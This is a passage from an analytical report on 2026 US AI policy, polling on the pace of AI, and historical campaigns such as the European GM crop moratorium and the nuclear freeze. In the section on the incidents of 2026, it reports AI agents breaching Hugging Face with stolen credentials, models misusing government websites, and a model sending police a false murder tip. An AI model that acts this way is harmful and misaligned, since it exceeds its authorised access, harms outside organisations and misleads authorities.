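That same month, however, Trump's administration blocked two of Anthropic's most advanced models for several weeks because officials feared that people could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The administration used export controls, since Congress had passed no law on AI safety. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model after officials found similar capabilities, according to Nolan. These orders limited access to finished models but did not stop companies from training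 new ones. Still, they show that a president who rejects a slowdown may hold back particular models for national security reasons.

In September, Trump called the companies' warnings a hoax and wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and wanted companies to lead in making AI safer.

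On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four levels of checks on companies, some by outside evaluators and independent board members. Trump described it as "morally binding", Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility, and Amodei called it only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead and letting companies police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

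The accord includes outside evaluators, one of Amodei's three steps, but no slowdown. It let Trump respond to the companies' concerns without accepting their main request. If voters think the accord settled the matter, it could reduce demand for stricter rules, as Wlezien's thermostat theory predicts for a well-publicised compromise.

That day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and asked Congress to write the change into law. This could make future polls harder to compare with earlier ones, because a respondent who has heard officials call an ordinary government chatbot "super intelligence" may answer a question about banning superintelligence differently from someone asked the same question in 2025.

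### The states and Congress

Several states have passed AI laws while federal rules have loosened. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block enforcement of state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt, through that year's defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although a presidential order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

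California, New York and Illinois have the strongest laws on frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, while New York's gives them 72 hours to report. Illinois adds annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws limits the pace of development.

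On 3 September 2026 the sponsors of these laws went further, asking all the leading developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it. They said they still wanted governments to act, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to the New York State Assembly.

Five weeks after the companies' employees had asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, lawmakers were asking the companies to arrange one. Johnson also wanted companies to lead on safety, but OpenAI had said that governments must decide. Growing agreement that a slowdown may be necessary has not produced a policy, partly because people disagree about who should organise it.

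In Congress, the main proposals range from audits to a ban. A bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would license independent auditors and require frontier developers to hire them regularly. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes its audits as stronger than those in Illinois, because the auditors would judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate as well as whether the company followed them. But the bill as then written could not force a company to follow the auditors' advice.

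Many House Democrats have also become more willing to restrict AI data centres. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill for a moratorium on data centres in March 2026, prominent moderates in their party attacked it. By July the idea was "going mainstream" among Democrats, according to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026). This is some evidence against Leicht's argument that an early demand for a moratorium would only help moderates distance themselves from the campaign. However, opposition to data centres has many causes, and support for a moratorium may have grown for reasons unrelated to the bill.

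The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 is the strictest of these proposals. It would ban superintelligence and require federal approval before anyone could deploy advanced AI systems. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

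Some employees of AI companies endorsed Senator Sanders's 2026 bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which could send their own employers' executives to prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. These employees went further than the best-known company insiders had in 2023, when they asked for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

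| Measure | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Mandatory reporting of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Trump's executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government review of new models | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Safety standards | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety standards | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
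| Illinois' SB 315 | Safety standards with audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Transparency rules and audits | Proposed in 2026; Congress had passed no AI safety law by mid-September |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence | In committee; Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Signed on 29 September 2026, without legal force |

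No pause has become law, and no measure in force is meant to slow frontier development. Developers have fewer federal legal duties than they had under Biden's order. Elite demands for restriction grew while federal policy loosened. Wlezien's thermostat theory would predict this, but it cannot explain the whole change, because Amodei and others also said that the danger had increased.

### Changes of mind and changes of audience

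Public demands can become stronger because many individuals change their minds or because different people become prominent. Following the same people over time, as a panel survey does, distinguishes between these explanations.

| Person | Position in 2023 | Later position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Signed the pause letter and the extinction statement | Signed the superintelligence statement in 2025 |
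| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | Signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter | Signed the superintelligence statement in 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed the extinction statement | Called for a slowdown in 2026 but opposes a pause |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Signed the extinction statement and asked Congress for regulation | Told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", and asked for light-touch federal rules; supported a slowdown in 2026 |
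| Elon Musk, xAI | Signed the pause letter, then launched an AI company | Agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 |

Bengio's position changed little, while Hinton and Amodei moved towards stronger restrictions. Altman's support for restriction weakened and then grew again, much like public concern over the same period. Musk signed a letter and still went on to build what it warned about. These five people are famous partly because of their positions, so they are not a fair sample of the field, but their histories show that elite opinion has not moved steadily in one direction.

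People may also endorse a stricter proposal because it has just become available, not because their views have changed. Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in September, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. He may have become more worried during those eight weeks, or he may have wanted a ban all along and signed the milder statement because it was the one available.

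### Whether the companies mean it

Critics argue that company leaders call for a slowdown because it would be good for business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company may benefit if the others cannot catch up. Trent thinks that slowing the frontier would protect established companies from competitors, and that Anthropic has long used existential risk as marketing. Sacks called Amodei's proposal an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He added that the companies could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

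Some of what Amodei has written is compatible with this. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic also declined to sign a July industry letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison reports that Amodei instead wanted a crackdown on companies that train cheap models on the outputs of expensive ones. There are real safety arguments for such a crackdown, but it would also protect Anthropic's income.

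Altman and Musk's agreement is harder to explain with the moat theory, because Anthropic's closest rivals should have opposed a slowdown that mainly protected its lead. They could still have hoped that rules would keep out smaller companies, but that would explain Nvidia's opposition more easily than their support, since Nvidia sells chips to everyone.

Sacrifices are better evidence of a company's sincerity than essays. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Yet Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at about the same time, so the delay may not have been much of a sacrifice. On the day of the White House Accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models hacked other organisations.

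Ordinary employees had less to gain from a public relations campaign, and the 267 anonymous signatories of the July statement received no personal credit for it. Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also own very valuable shares, which could lose value in a real slowdown. The employees' signatures are probably better evidence of genuine concern than their employers' endorsements, although the statement asked for too little to show how much money they would give up.

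CA23 doubts Anthropic for a different reason. On this view, the company is sincere about slowing down but plans to race until it has the most capable AI it can still control, and only then use its lead for safety research. Amodei denies that a "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Most of what Anthropic has done so far fits both accounts, because under either one it would develop AI quickly now and support a slowdown later.

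A company can believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer the solution that suits it best. For advocates of a pause, the more practical concern is whether companies' support would last if their incentives changed. Altman's support for strict rules weakened between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic now faces a similar test because it began selling shares to the public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If Congress takes up a law with the speed limits that Amodei proposed that month, the company's new shareholders may have reason to oppose him.

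## Opinion and organised pressure before and after the incidents of 2026

Company leaders cited the incidents of summer 2026 when they called for a slowdown. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI earlier that year and again in the autumn, so comparing the results gives a rough test of how the public reacts when AI systems do something alarming.

### What happened and when people learned of it

During 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems. The best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was training. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) begins on 7 May, when the training run started. OpenAI found out late that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, it asked for some login credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been, because the attacker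 had used them.

People were discussing the breach publicly by 22 July. OpenAI described it at a security conference on 5 August and published a full report on 26 August. By then, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), it was clear that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs weeks before the breach.

The other companies' cases also became public some time after they happened. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case from July, in which a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. Hendrix notes that Meta said one of its models had breached another company.

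A study of opinion should date an incident from when people heard about it. A poll from late July can measure only the first reaction to the OpenAI breach, and a poll from early October is too early to measure any reaction to Anthropic's disclosure.

OpenAI, the company responsible for the breach, called it a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). It thus agreed with campaigners that the incident pointed to a larger danger, whereas Birkland's work on disasters suggests that a company would describe its own accident as narrowly as possible. This agreement left the public with fewer conflicting accounts to weigh than usual.

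### The same 71% in May and October

The Economist and YouGov run a regular joint poll of Americans. In early May, 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast, and in early October 71% said it was advancing too quickly. Comparing only these two figures would show no change over the summer.

But the two polls used different questions and samples. In May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked people whether they thought AI was advancing too fast, at the right pace or too slowly. The October poll also let respondents say they didn't know. The May sample represented all adult citizens, while the October sample represented only registered voters.

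The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll from 29 May to 1 June is a better match because it used October's wording, and 65% said "too quickly". YouGov (2026) also polled people on 25–27 July, a few days after the breach became public, using the same answer options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives an earlier figure. The last column of the table leaves out people who gave no opinion.

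| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Sample | Too quickly or too fast | Don't know or not sure | Too quickly, among people with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Adults | 63% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May (different question) | Adult citizens | 71% | Not offered | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Adult citizens | 65% | 12% | 74% |
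| The Economist/YouGov, 25–27 July | Adult citizens | 63% | 11% | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Registered voters | 71% | 7% | 76% |

On the matched question, the share of respondents saying "too quickly" rose 6 points from early June to October, and 8 points from late July to October. The margin of error for the difference between two of these polls is about 5 points, so the rise is probably not due to chance alone.

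The change of sample could explain part of the rise. If four in five adult citizens are registered to vote and nobody changed their mind, then 71% of registered voters already thought in June that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 41% of unregistered citizens did, because 0.8 × 71 + 0.2 × 41 = 65. Unregistered people often have no opinion on political subjects, but a gap of 30 points would be surprisingly large, so some of the rise is probably real.

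Most Americans with a view on the speed of AI already thought it was too fast before the incidents became known, so the change does not look like a surge of alarm. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too quickly" was almost the same in October as in Pew Research Center's February survey. Between June and October, the share who thought the pace was about right fell only from 22% to 21%, while the share without an opinion fell from 12% to 7%.

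The July poll is useful because it was taken after the breach became public but before most of the summer's other events, including the statement by employees of AI companies. Concern about the pace of AI was no higher than in June, and the share of people who did not trust AI to make ethical decisions went from 75% to 73%. A few days may have been too short for the story of AI agents breaking into another company to increase distrust, and most participants in focus groups held in August had still not heard of the breach.

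### A widening gap between the parties

The national figures do not show the large difference between Democrats and Republicans. YouGov (2026) gives the figures by party for the poll that ended on 1 June.

| Share saying AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May–1 June | 25–27 July | 2–5 October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 71% | 68% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| Republicans | 66% | 56% | 59% |
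| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 5 points | 12 points | 23 points |

The party groups are smaller than the full samples, so the margin of error for a change within one party is roughly 8 points. The Democrats' rise of 14 points between July and October is well above that margin, while the Republicans' rise of 3 points could easily be chance. Independents moved towards the Democrats' position.

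This fits Zaller's theory of elite cues. Democratic candidates used Trump's resistance to AI regulation as a line of attack in the midterms, according to a Washington Post article that Hendrix quotes. In September, a Democrat who heard that AI was dangerous was also hearing that Trump would do nothing about it. But the gap had apparently begun to widen by late July, so the leaders' quarrel in September may have enlarged an existing division.

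AI had been less partisan than other major issues at the start of the year. In February and March, researchers asked Americans whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled various issues better than he had. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by 65 points on AI regulation, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. The gap on AI was still very large, but 24% of respondents thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, the highest share for any issue in the survey.

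The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who helps to run the Annenberg surveys, said at the time that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do". Once politicians acted, Democratic and Republican voters reacted differently. Hearing about the breach had made conservatives in the August focus groups more willing to believe in a catastrophe, but the national polls show no similar effect on Republicans. Perhaps few of them heard the story at length from someone they trusted.

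### What had changed before July

The best-designed survey within 2026 ended just too early to measure the effect of the incidents. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed 1,241 people twice, between 17 February and 20 March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended three days before 22 July, so the survey shows what was already changing without the incidents.

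| Answer | February–March | June–July | Average change in the same people's answers, with 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 points (9.0 to 16.1) |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 points (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 points (−5.1 to 2.3) |

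Only the first change is clearly larger than chance would explain. In about four months, many Americans turned against data centres in their area without becoming more pessimistic about AI. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI did not rise either, going from 78% to 76%. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, a very different partisan pattern from the one in the polls about the pace of AI.

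The repeated interviews also show how stable each person's opinion is. The correlation between people's answers in the two waves was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that people's first answers did not help predict their second. Quite a lot of people therefore changed their answers, even on the question where the national total hardly moved, although some of this is probably carelessness or a switch between "somewhat" and "very". Opinion on AI seems able to stay steady through a few quiet months and still shift in a crisis.

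Fear for jobs had also risen before the incidents. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. In the Economist/YouGov poll of early May, 51% of respondents were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depended on.

### Priorities and British opinion

The incidents did little to raise AI among voters' priorities. In Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 3% of voters named AI as the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% did, a change too small to be meaningful in a sample of ordinary size. In the same polls, 46% and then 45% named the cost of living.

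In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, taken after OpenAI's full report and around the time of Amodei's essay, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of these voters thought AI was moving too fast. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who wants AI regulation, commissioned the poll. He would presumably have liked AI to rank higher, so the low ranking is more believable than if an AI company had paid for the poll.

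YouGov published its poll of 18–21 September under a headline saying that Americans' concerns about AI were rising quickly. That would fit the Economist/YouGov readings, which had not changed by late July but had changed by early October. The September poll began six days after Amodei's essay, so its results are at least as likely to reflect the argument about a slowdown as the breach itself.

Britain offers a partial comparison because it had no midterm elections. In September, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern there too. In early October, three in five Britons said they were not fans of the big AI companies, as *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported. If worry rose in both countries at about the same time, the American election campaign cannot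 be the only cause.

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October, emphasises privacy and trust, and AI escaping human control was not the main British worry. About half of Britons were using AI every week. British opinion had also been getting more negative for three years, so a worse result in September than in an earlier poll may only continue that trend.

### Why the causes cannot be separated

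The employees' statement, OpenAI's report, Amodei's essay, Trump's reply and the Sanders–Casar bill all came between the polls of late July and early October, during an election campaign and a steady run of news about job losses. The rise of about 8 points between the polls reflects the combined effects of all these events, the change of sample and chance, and the two figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

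The causes also affected one another. Amodei cited the breach as a reason for his essay, Trump was replying to the companies, and Democrats used Trump's reply in their campaigns. If nobody would have made an attack advertisement without the breach, it would be unclear, even with perfect data, whether to count a voter's reaction to that advertisement as an effect of the breach.

Weekly polls that put the same question to the same kind of sample could show whether concern jumped after 22 July, jumped after 12 September or rose gradually. Jones's daily survey of support for AI development comes closest to this, but it asks only 11 people a day, or about 330 a month. If answers on its seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 2, the margin of error for a change from one month to the next is about 0.3 points. The survey could therefore detect a sudden drop as large as four months of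 the recent decline, but not one much smaller.

When news breaks during a survey, researchers can also compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after, which leaves little time for other events to affect the answers. The Annenberg survey would have allowed this comparison if its second wave had lasted another two weeks. Its researchers could still interview the same people a third time and ask which incidents they had heard of. Suppose opposition to the pace of AI rose by 9 points among people who knew of the breach and by 3 points among people who did not. The breach would then account for about 6 points of the rise among those who knew of it, provided opinion in the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. That is a strong assumption, because people who follow the news also heard more from Amodei, Trump and Sanders.

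A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could tell some people about the breach, others about Amodei's essay and others about the parties' positions, and interview them all again a few months later.

### Protests and approaches to legislators

People protested against AI development long before the incidents. PauseAI held demonstrations in 2023, and in September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of the protest group Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco.

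Protests continued after the incidents. On 29 September 2026, demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference. Around the beginning of October, a small group held up signs at New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, as a photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows. These events do not show that protest grew. Comparing PauseAI's and Stop AI's membership in June and October would be a better test of growth, because journalists photograph more protests when a subject is in the news.

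The size of the New York group is still informative, because about two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and few of them protested. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and also brought up the film *Terminator*. He did not talk about joining anything, and said "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Granovetter's model may not fit him, because he doubts that acting would work, and a larger crowd might not change his mind.

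Campaigners were also approaching legislators before the incidents. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign by the nonprofit ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. American legislators became more active after the breach. Within nine weeks of the first public reports, a congressman had asked for mandatory rules, the sponsors of three state laws had asked for a pacing agreement, and Sanders and Casar had proposed their ban.

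Organised pressure showed the clearest increase after the incidents, but it began with insiders. A legislator can respond to an open letter from AI employees without hearing from any constituents. Weekly counts of calls and letters to congressional offices would show whether voters were also pressing for action.

### Data centres, campaign money and the midterms

Local opposition to data centres rose well before the incidents. By early 2025, the research project Data Center Watch had counted 142 groups organising against them in 24 states, and estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion over two years. The 12-point rise in the Annenberg surveys came in the first half of 2026.

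It is less clear whether opposition kept rising after July. In the Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 60% opposed a new data centre in their community, 24% supported one and 16% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, opposition was already 71%, so Quinnipiac's figure of 72% in September is weak evidence of any further rise.

The year's largest mobilisation came in November, when voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data-centre construction. Organisers usually have to qualify a measure for the ballot months before election day, so many of these campaigns probably began before most people had heard of Hugging Face. The incidents may have brought them a few more votes, but organisers did most of the preparation for other reasons.

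Political spending on AI also began before the incidents. The political committee Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. These sums are not final election totals, but they suggest that opponents of strict rules started earlier and with much more money.

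The industry made Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, one of its main spending targets when he ran for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June, a month before the breach became public, and in September he started the group that commissioned the poll on voters' priorities. The loss came too early to show how voters felt after the incidents, and a single primary with several candidates is weak evidence that the industry's spending decided the result. Campaigns also spend most heavily in the last weeks before an election, so an increase in spending after July would not by itself show that the incidents had led donors to give more.

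In the midterms as a whole, AI mattered more because of data centres than because of the risk of losing control of AI. Fortune reports that data centres were prominent in major races by early October. In the same AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. This gave Democrats a reason to raise the subject, but Trump was also unpopular on other issues, and the economy and democracy ranked far above AI in election-day polls. The Democrats' victory is therefore poor evidence that voters wanted AI to slow down.

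### Whether warnings build into mobilisation

Some advocates hope that each open letter or resignation leaves a few more people ready to act when something goes wrong. The record of 2026 supports this for people close to AI policy. Sanders's data-centre bill drew on the statements of 2023 and 2025, and the organisers of the employees' statement could hardly have published it within a week of the first public discussion of the breach without earlier work to build on.

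There is little sign that repeated warnings have had a cumulative effect on the general public. After more than three years of them, 4% of voters put AI among the country's two biggest issues. Annenberg researchers found only one large change in opinion before July. It concerned data centres, and it happened while people were hearing no more about AI than before. The summer's warnings and incidents may have changed the views of Democrats and independents, but the organised action voters took in November targeted data centres.

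A rival account is that local and economic grievances produced most of the support for restrictions. In February, RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. More than half therefore worried most about electricity costs or blackouts. People who get a higher bill every month can see the problem without an expert's warning, so Downs's cycle of boredom might not apply to them.

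In the Economist/YouGov poll of late May and early June, 60% of respondents opposed a data centre in their community, and 22% agreed that everyone on earth would die if anybody built artificial superintelligence. Even if all of the 22% were opponents, another 38% of respondents, nearly two-thirds of all opponents, opposed the data centre without agreeing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Some of them may have thought extinction possible but not certain, so these figures do not show how much of the opposition milder fears of extinction could explain.

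The rival account also leaves some findings unexplained. In the same poll, 48% said that new data centres were bad for the country as a whole, an objection that goes beyond noise or a local power line. In Annenberg's June and July polling on AI's effects over ten years, more people expected harm to privacy (69%) and to children's safety online (61%) than to jobs (58%). Neither privacy nor children's safety is an economic or local concern. Electricity prices also do not explain why Democrats became so much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was advancing too quickly, even though both had turned against data centres to a similar extent.

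The two accounts seem to describe different groups. Local and economic complaints best explain why voters organised against data centres, while warnings and incidents best explain why legislators and company employees asked for a slowdown. Sanders has tried to unite the two groups by presenting the data-centre votes as a mandate for his ban on superintelligence. Many of these voters may not support the ban. The AI Policy Institute's June survey suggests that some would accept a local data centre if it came with safety rules and protections for workers, which a company can offer without slowing its research.

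## Campaigns that won restrictions before a disaster

Most people who want an AI pause hope to win it before AI causes a catastrophe. Others have tried to restrict earlier technologies before a disaster. In the late 1990s, opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops stopped new approvals in the European Union for almost five years. In the early 1980s, Americans who wanted to halt the nuclear arms race won nearly every local vote they called, but never got the agreement they asked for. In 1974, biologists paused some of their own experiments because nobody knew how dangerous the work was.

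### Genetically modified crops in Europe

GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered, for example to make them resist pests. In the early 1990s, most European governments favored them because they thought GM crops would make their farms more competitive. Under a 1990 EU law, companies needed approval to sell a GM crop. A member country could still temporarily ban an approved crop if it had reason to think the crop was dangerous.

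At the end of 1996, American soybeans and maize arrived in European ports with unlabelled GM varieties mixed in. Greenpeace began its first Europe-wide campaign against GM food at about the same time. Seifert (2006), in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public*, describes an unusual alliance of environmental groups, small farmers and supermarket chains. Campaigners tested food for GM ingredients and published blacklists, so a chain that sold GM food risked losing customers. In February 1999, during several weeks of hostile newspaper coverage, all the big British supermarkets promised to remove GM ingredients from their own brands.

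Governments restricted GM crops over the same period. Austria and Luxembourg banned an approved GM maize in early 1997, and France and Greece had banned varieties of GM oilseed rape by 1998. In June 1999, France, Greece, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block all new approvals until the EU had stricter rules. The EU amended the law in 2001, but the countries kept asking for further rules on labelling and liability, so this de facto moratorium lasted until May 2004.

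Even then, little changed on farms. Seifert notes that the next five approvals allowed companies to import and sell GM products but not to grow them. In 2009, European farmers planted about 95,000 hectares of GM crops, out of 134 million hectares worldwide.

Pollsters asked Europeans several times whether GM food should be encouraged. The table shows the share who agreed, among people with an opinion.

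| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |

Support fell steeply in Britain, France and Greece during the campaign. By 2002 support in Britain had recovered 9 of the 15 points it had lost, but the moratorium continued for another two years. Once a few governments were withholding approval, they could continue even if the public became less alarmed. Peters and Hogwood found that American agencies also stayed busy after public concern had peaked.

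The public usually wanted proof of safety first. Hellemans's *Consumer fear cancels European GM research* reports that in December 2001, 86% of people in the EU's 15 member states said GM food should be introduced only if it was proven safe. Americans give similar answers when pollsters ask about pausing AI until someone has shown it to be safe. In Europe, the law let governments act on the public's view of GM food by refusing approval.

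The same campaign achieved much less in the United States, where international groups tried to introduce it from 1999. A *Time* poll that January found that 81% of Americans wanted mandatory labels on GM food. But *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, reports that by late 1999 about 60% of the food in American grocery stores already came from GM crops. American officials had decided in the 1980s that existing laws were enough, and regulators generally treated a GM food like any other unless it posed a particular danger. American campaigners therefore had to get a new rule adopted, while European campaigners only had to persuade some governments to keep refusing approval.

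### Whether the GM campaign had a triggering disaster

Supporters of an AI pause sometimes cite the campaign against genetically modified (GM) food as a case in which people restricted a profitable technology without a warning shot. This is true in the narrow sense that GM food had not caused a disaster. In 2000, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of the GM foods then on sale.

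But Europeans had just lived through a different food disaster. For years, the British government had said that beef from herds with BSE, or "mad cow disease", was safe to eat. In March 1996 it announced that ten people had a fatal brain disease, probably because of BSE. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* describes how the government misled the public and then ordered the slaughter of millions of animals, at a cost of about $5.5 billion. The unlabelled American soybeans arrived about eight months after the announcement.

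*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* calls the importance of this failure for European views of GM food "impossible to exaggerate". It cites as evidence a rise in the share of Britons strongly opposed to GM food, from 29% in 1996 to 40% in 1998. Seifert also traces the mobilisation to BSE. Times Higher Education's *Getting to the root of European opposition to GMOs* quotes a report on European attitudes as saying that health scares led people to think firms and authorities would ignore risks for economic or political reasons.

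Other evidence suggests that BSE was only part of the cause:

- Many Europeans were uneasy before the crisis. In a 1995 survey, 60% of Austrians and 39% of Britons called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 21% of Americans.
- BSE alarmed people across Europe, but Spain, Portugal and Finland did not turn against GM crops as Britain and France did.
- The British outcry came almost three years after the BSE announcement. It followed a dispute over Arpad Pusztai, a scientist who lost his job after saying on television that he had evidence that GM food was harmful.

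The *PABE Final report*, based on focus groups in several European countries, calls it a "myth" among officials and companies that BSE was to blame for public distrust of regulators. Participants did not expect zero risk, but they kept asking what GM crops were for and objected to experts who treated a lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety. However, British officials had made that mistake about beef, so BSE may have been the most memorable example of a habit that people already disliked.

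BSE therefore probably made opposition to GM food spread faster and further, but it was not enough by itself to produce a moratorium. The case is weak evidence that a public with reasonable trust in its regulators would restrict a technology in advance, and better evidence that a disaster can increase opposition to an unrelated technology. If a government wrongly promised people that some other new product was safe, they might trust its promises about AI much less.

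Greenpeace had offices in many countries and a simple demand ready, so it could use two events it did not control, the BSE crisis and the arrival of the soybeans. Kingdon's theory of policy windows implies that advocates should prepare in this way. Monsanto, the largest seller of GM seeds, was less well prepared. Its 1998 advertising campaign in Britain backfired, and the share of consumers with a negative opinion of GM food rose from 44% before the campaign to 51% afterwards.

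### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, published a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. American peace groups had been asking for the United States to stop alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support the demand if it applied to both countries.

Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that five polls in 1983 found average support of 72% for a nuclear freeze and 20% opposition, almost the same as in 1982. In autumn 1982, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a nonbinding vote on it, in what was then the largest referendum on a single issue in American history. A rally in New York in June 1982 drew nearly a million people by Wittner's account, or about 750,000 according to a textbook from Macmillan. Churches, trade unions and more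 than 370 city councils also endorsed the freeze.

Congress was harder to persuade. In 1982 the House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes. It passed a freeze resolution in spring 1983, but the Republican Senate defeated a similar one. Maar argues in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that many politicians used the campaign's popularity to win elections and then weakened the resolution. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, which critics called "Star Wars", so he could offer frightened voters his own way out of the danger. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan was easily re-elected. By the late 1980s the movement had faded from public view.

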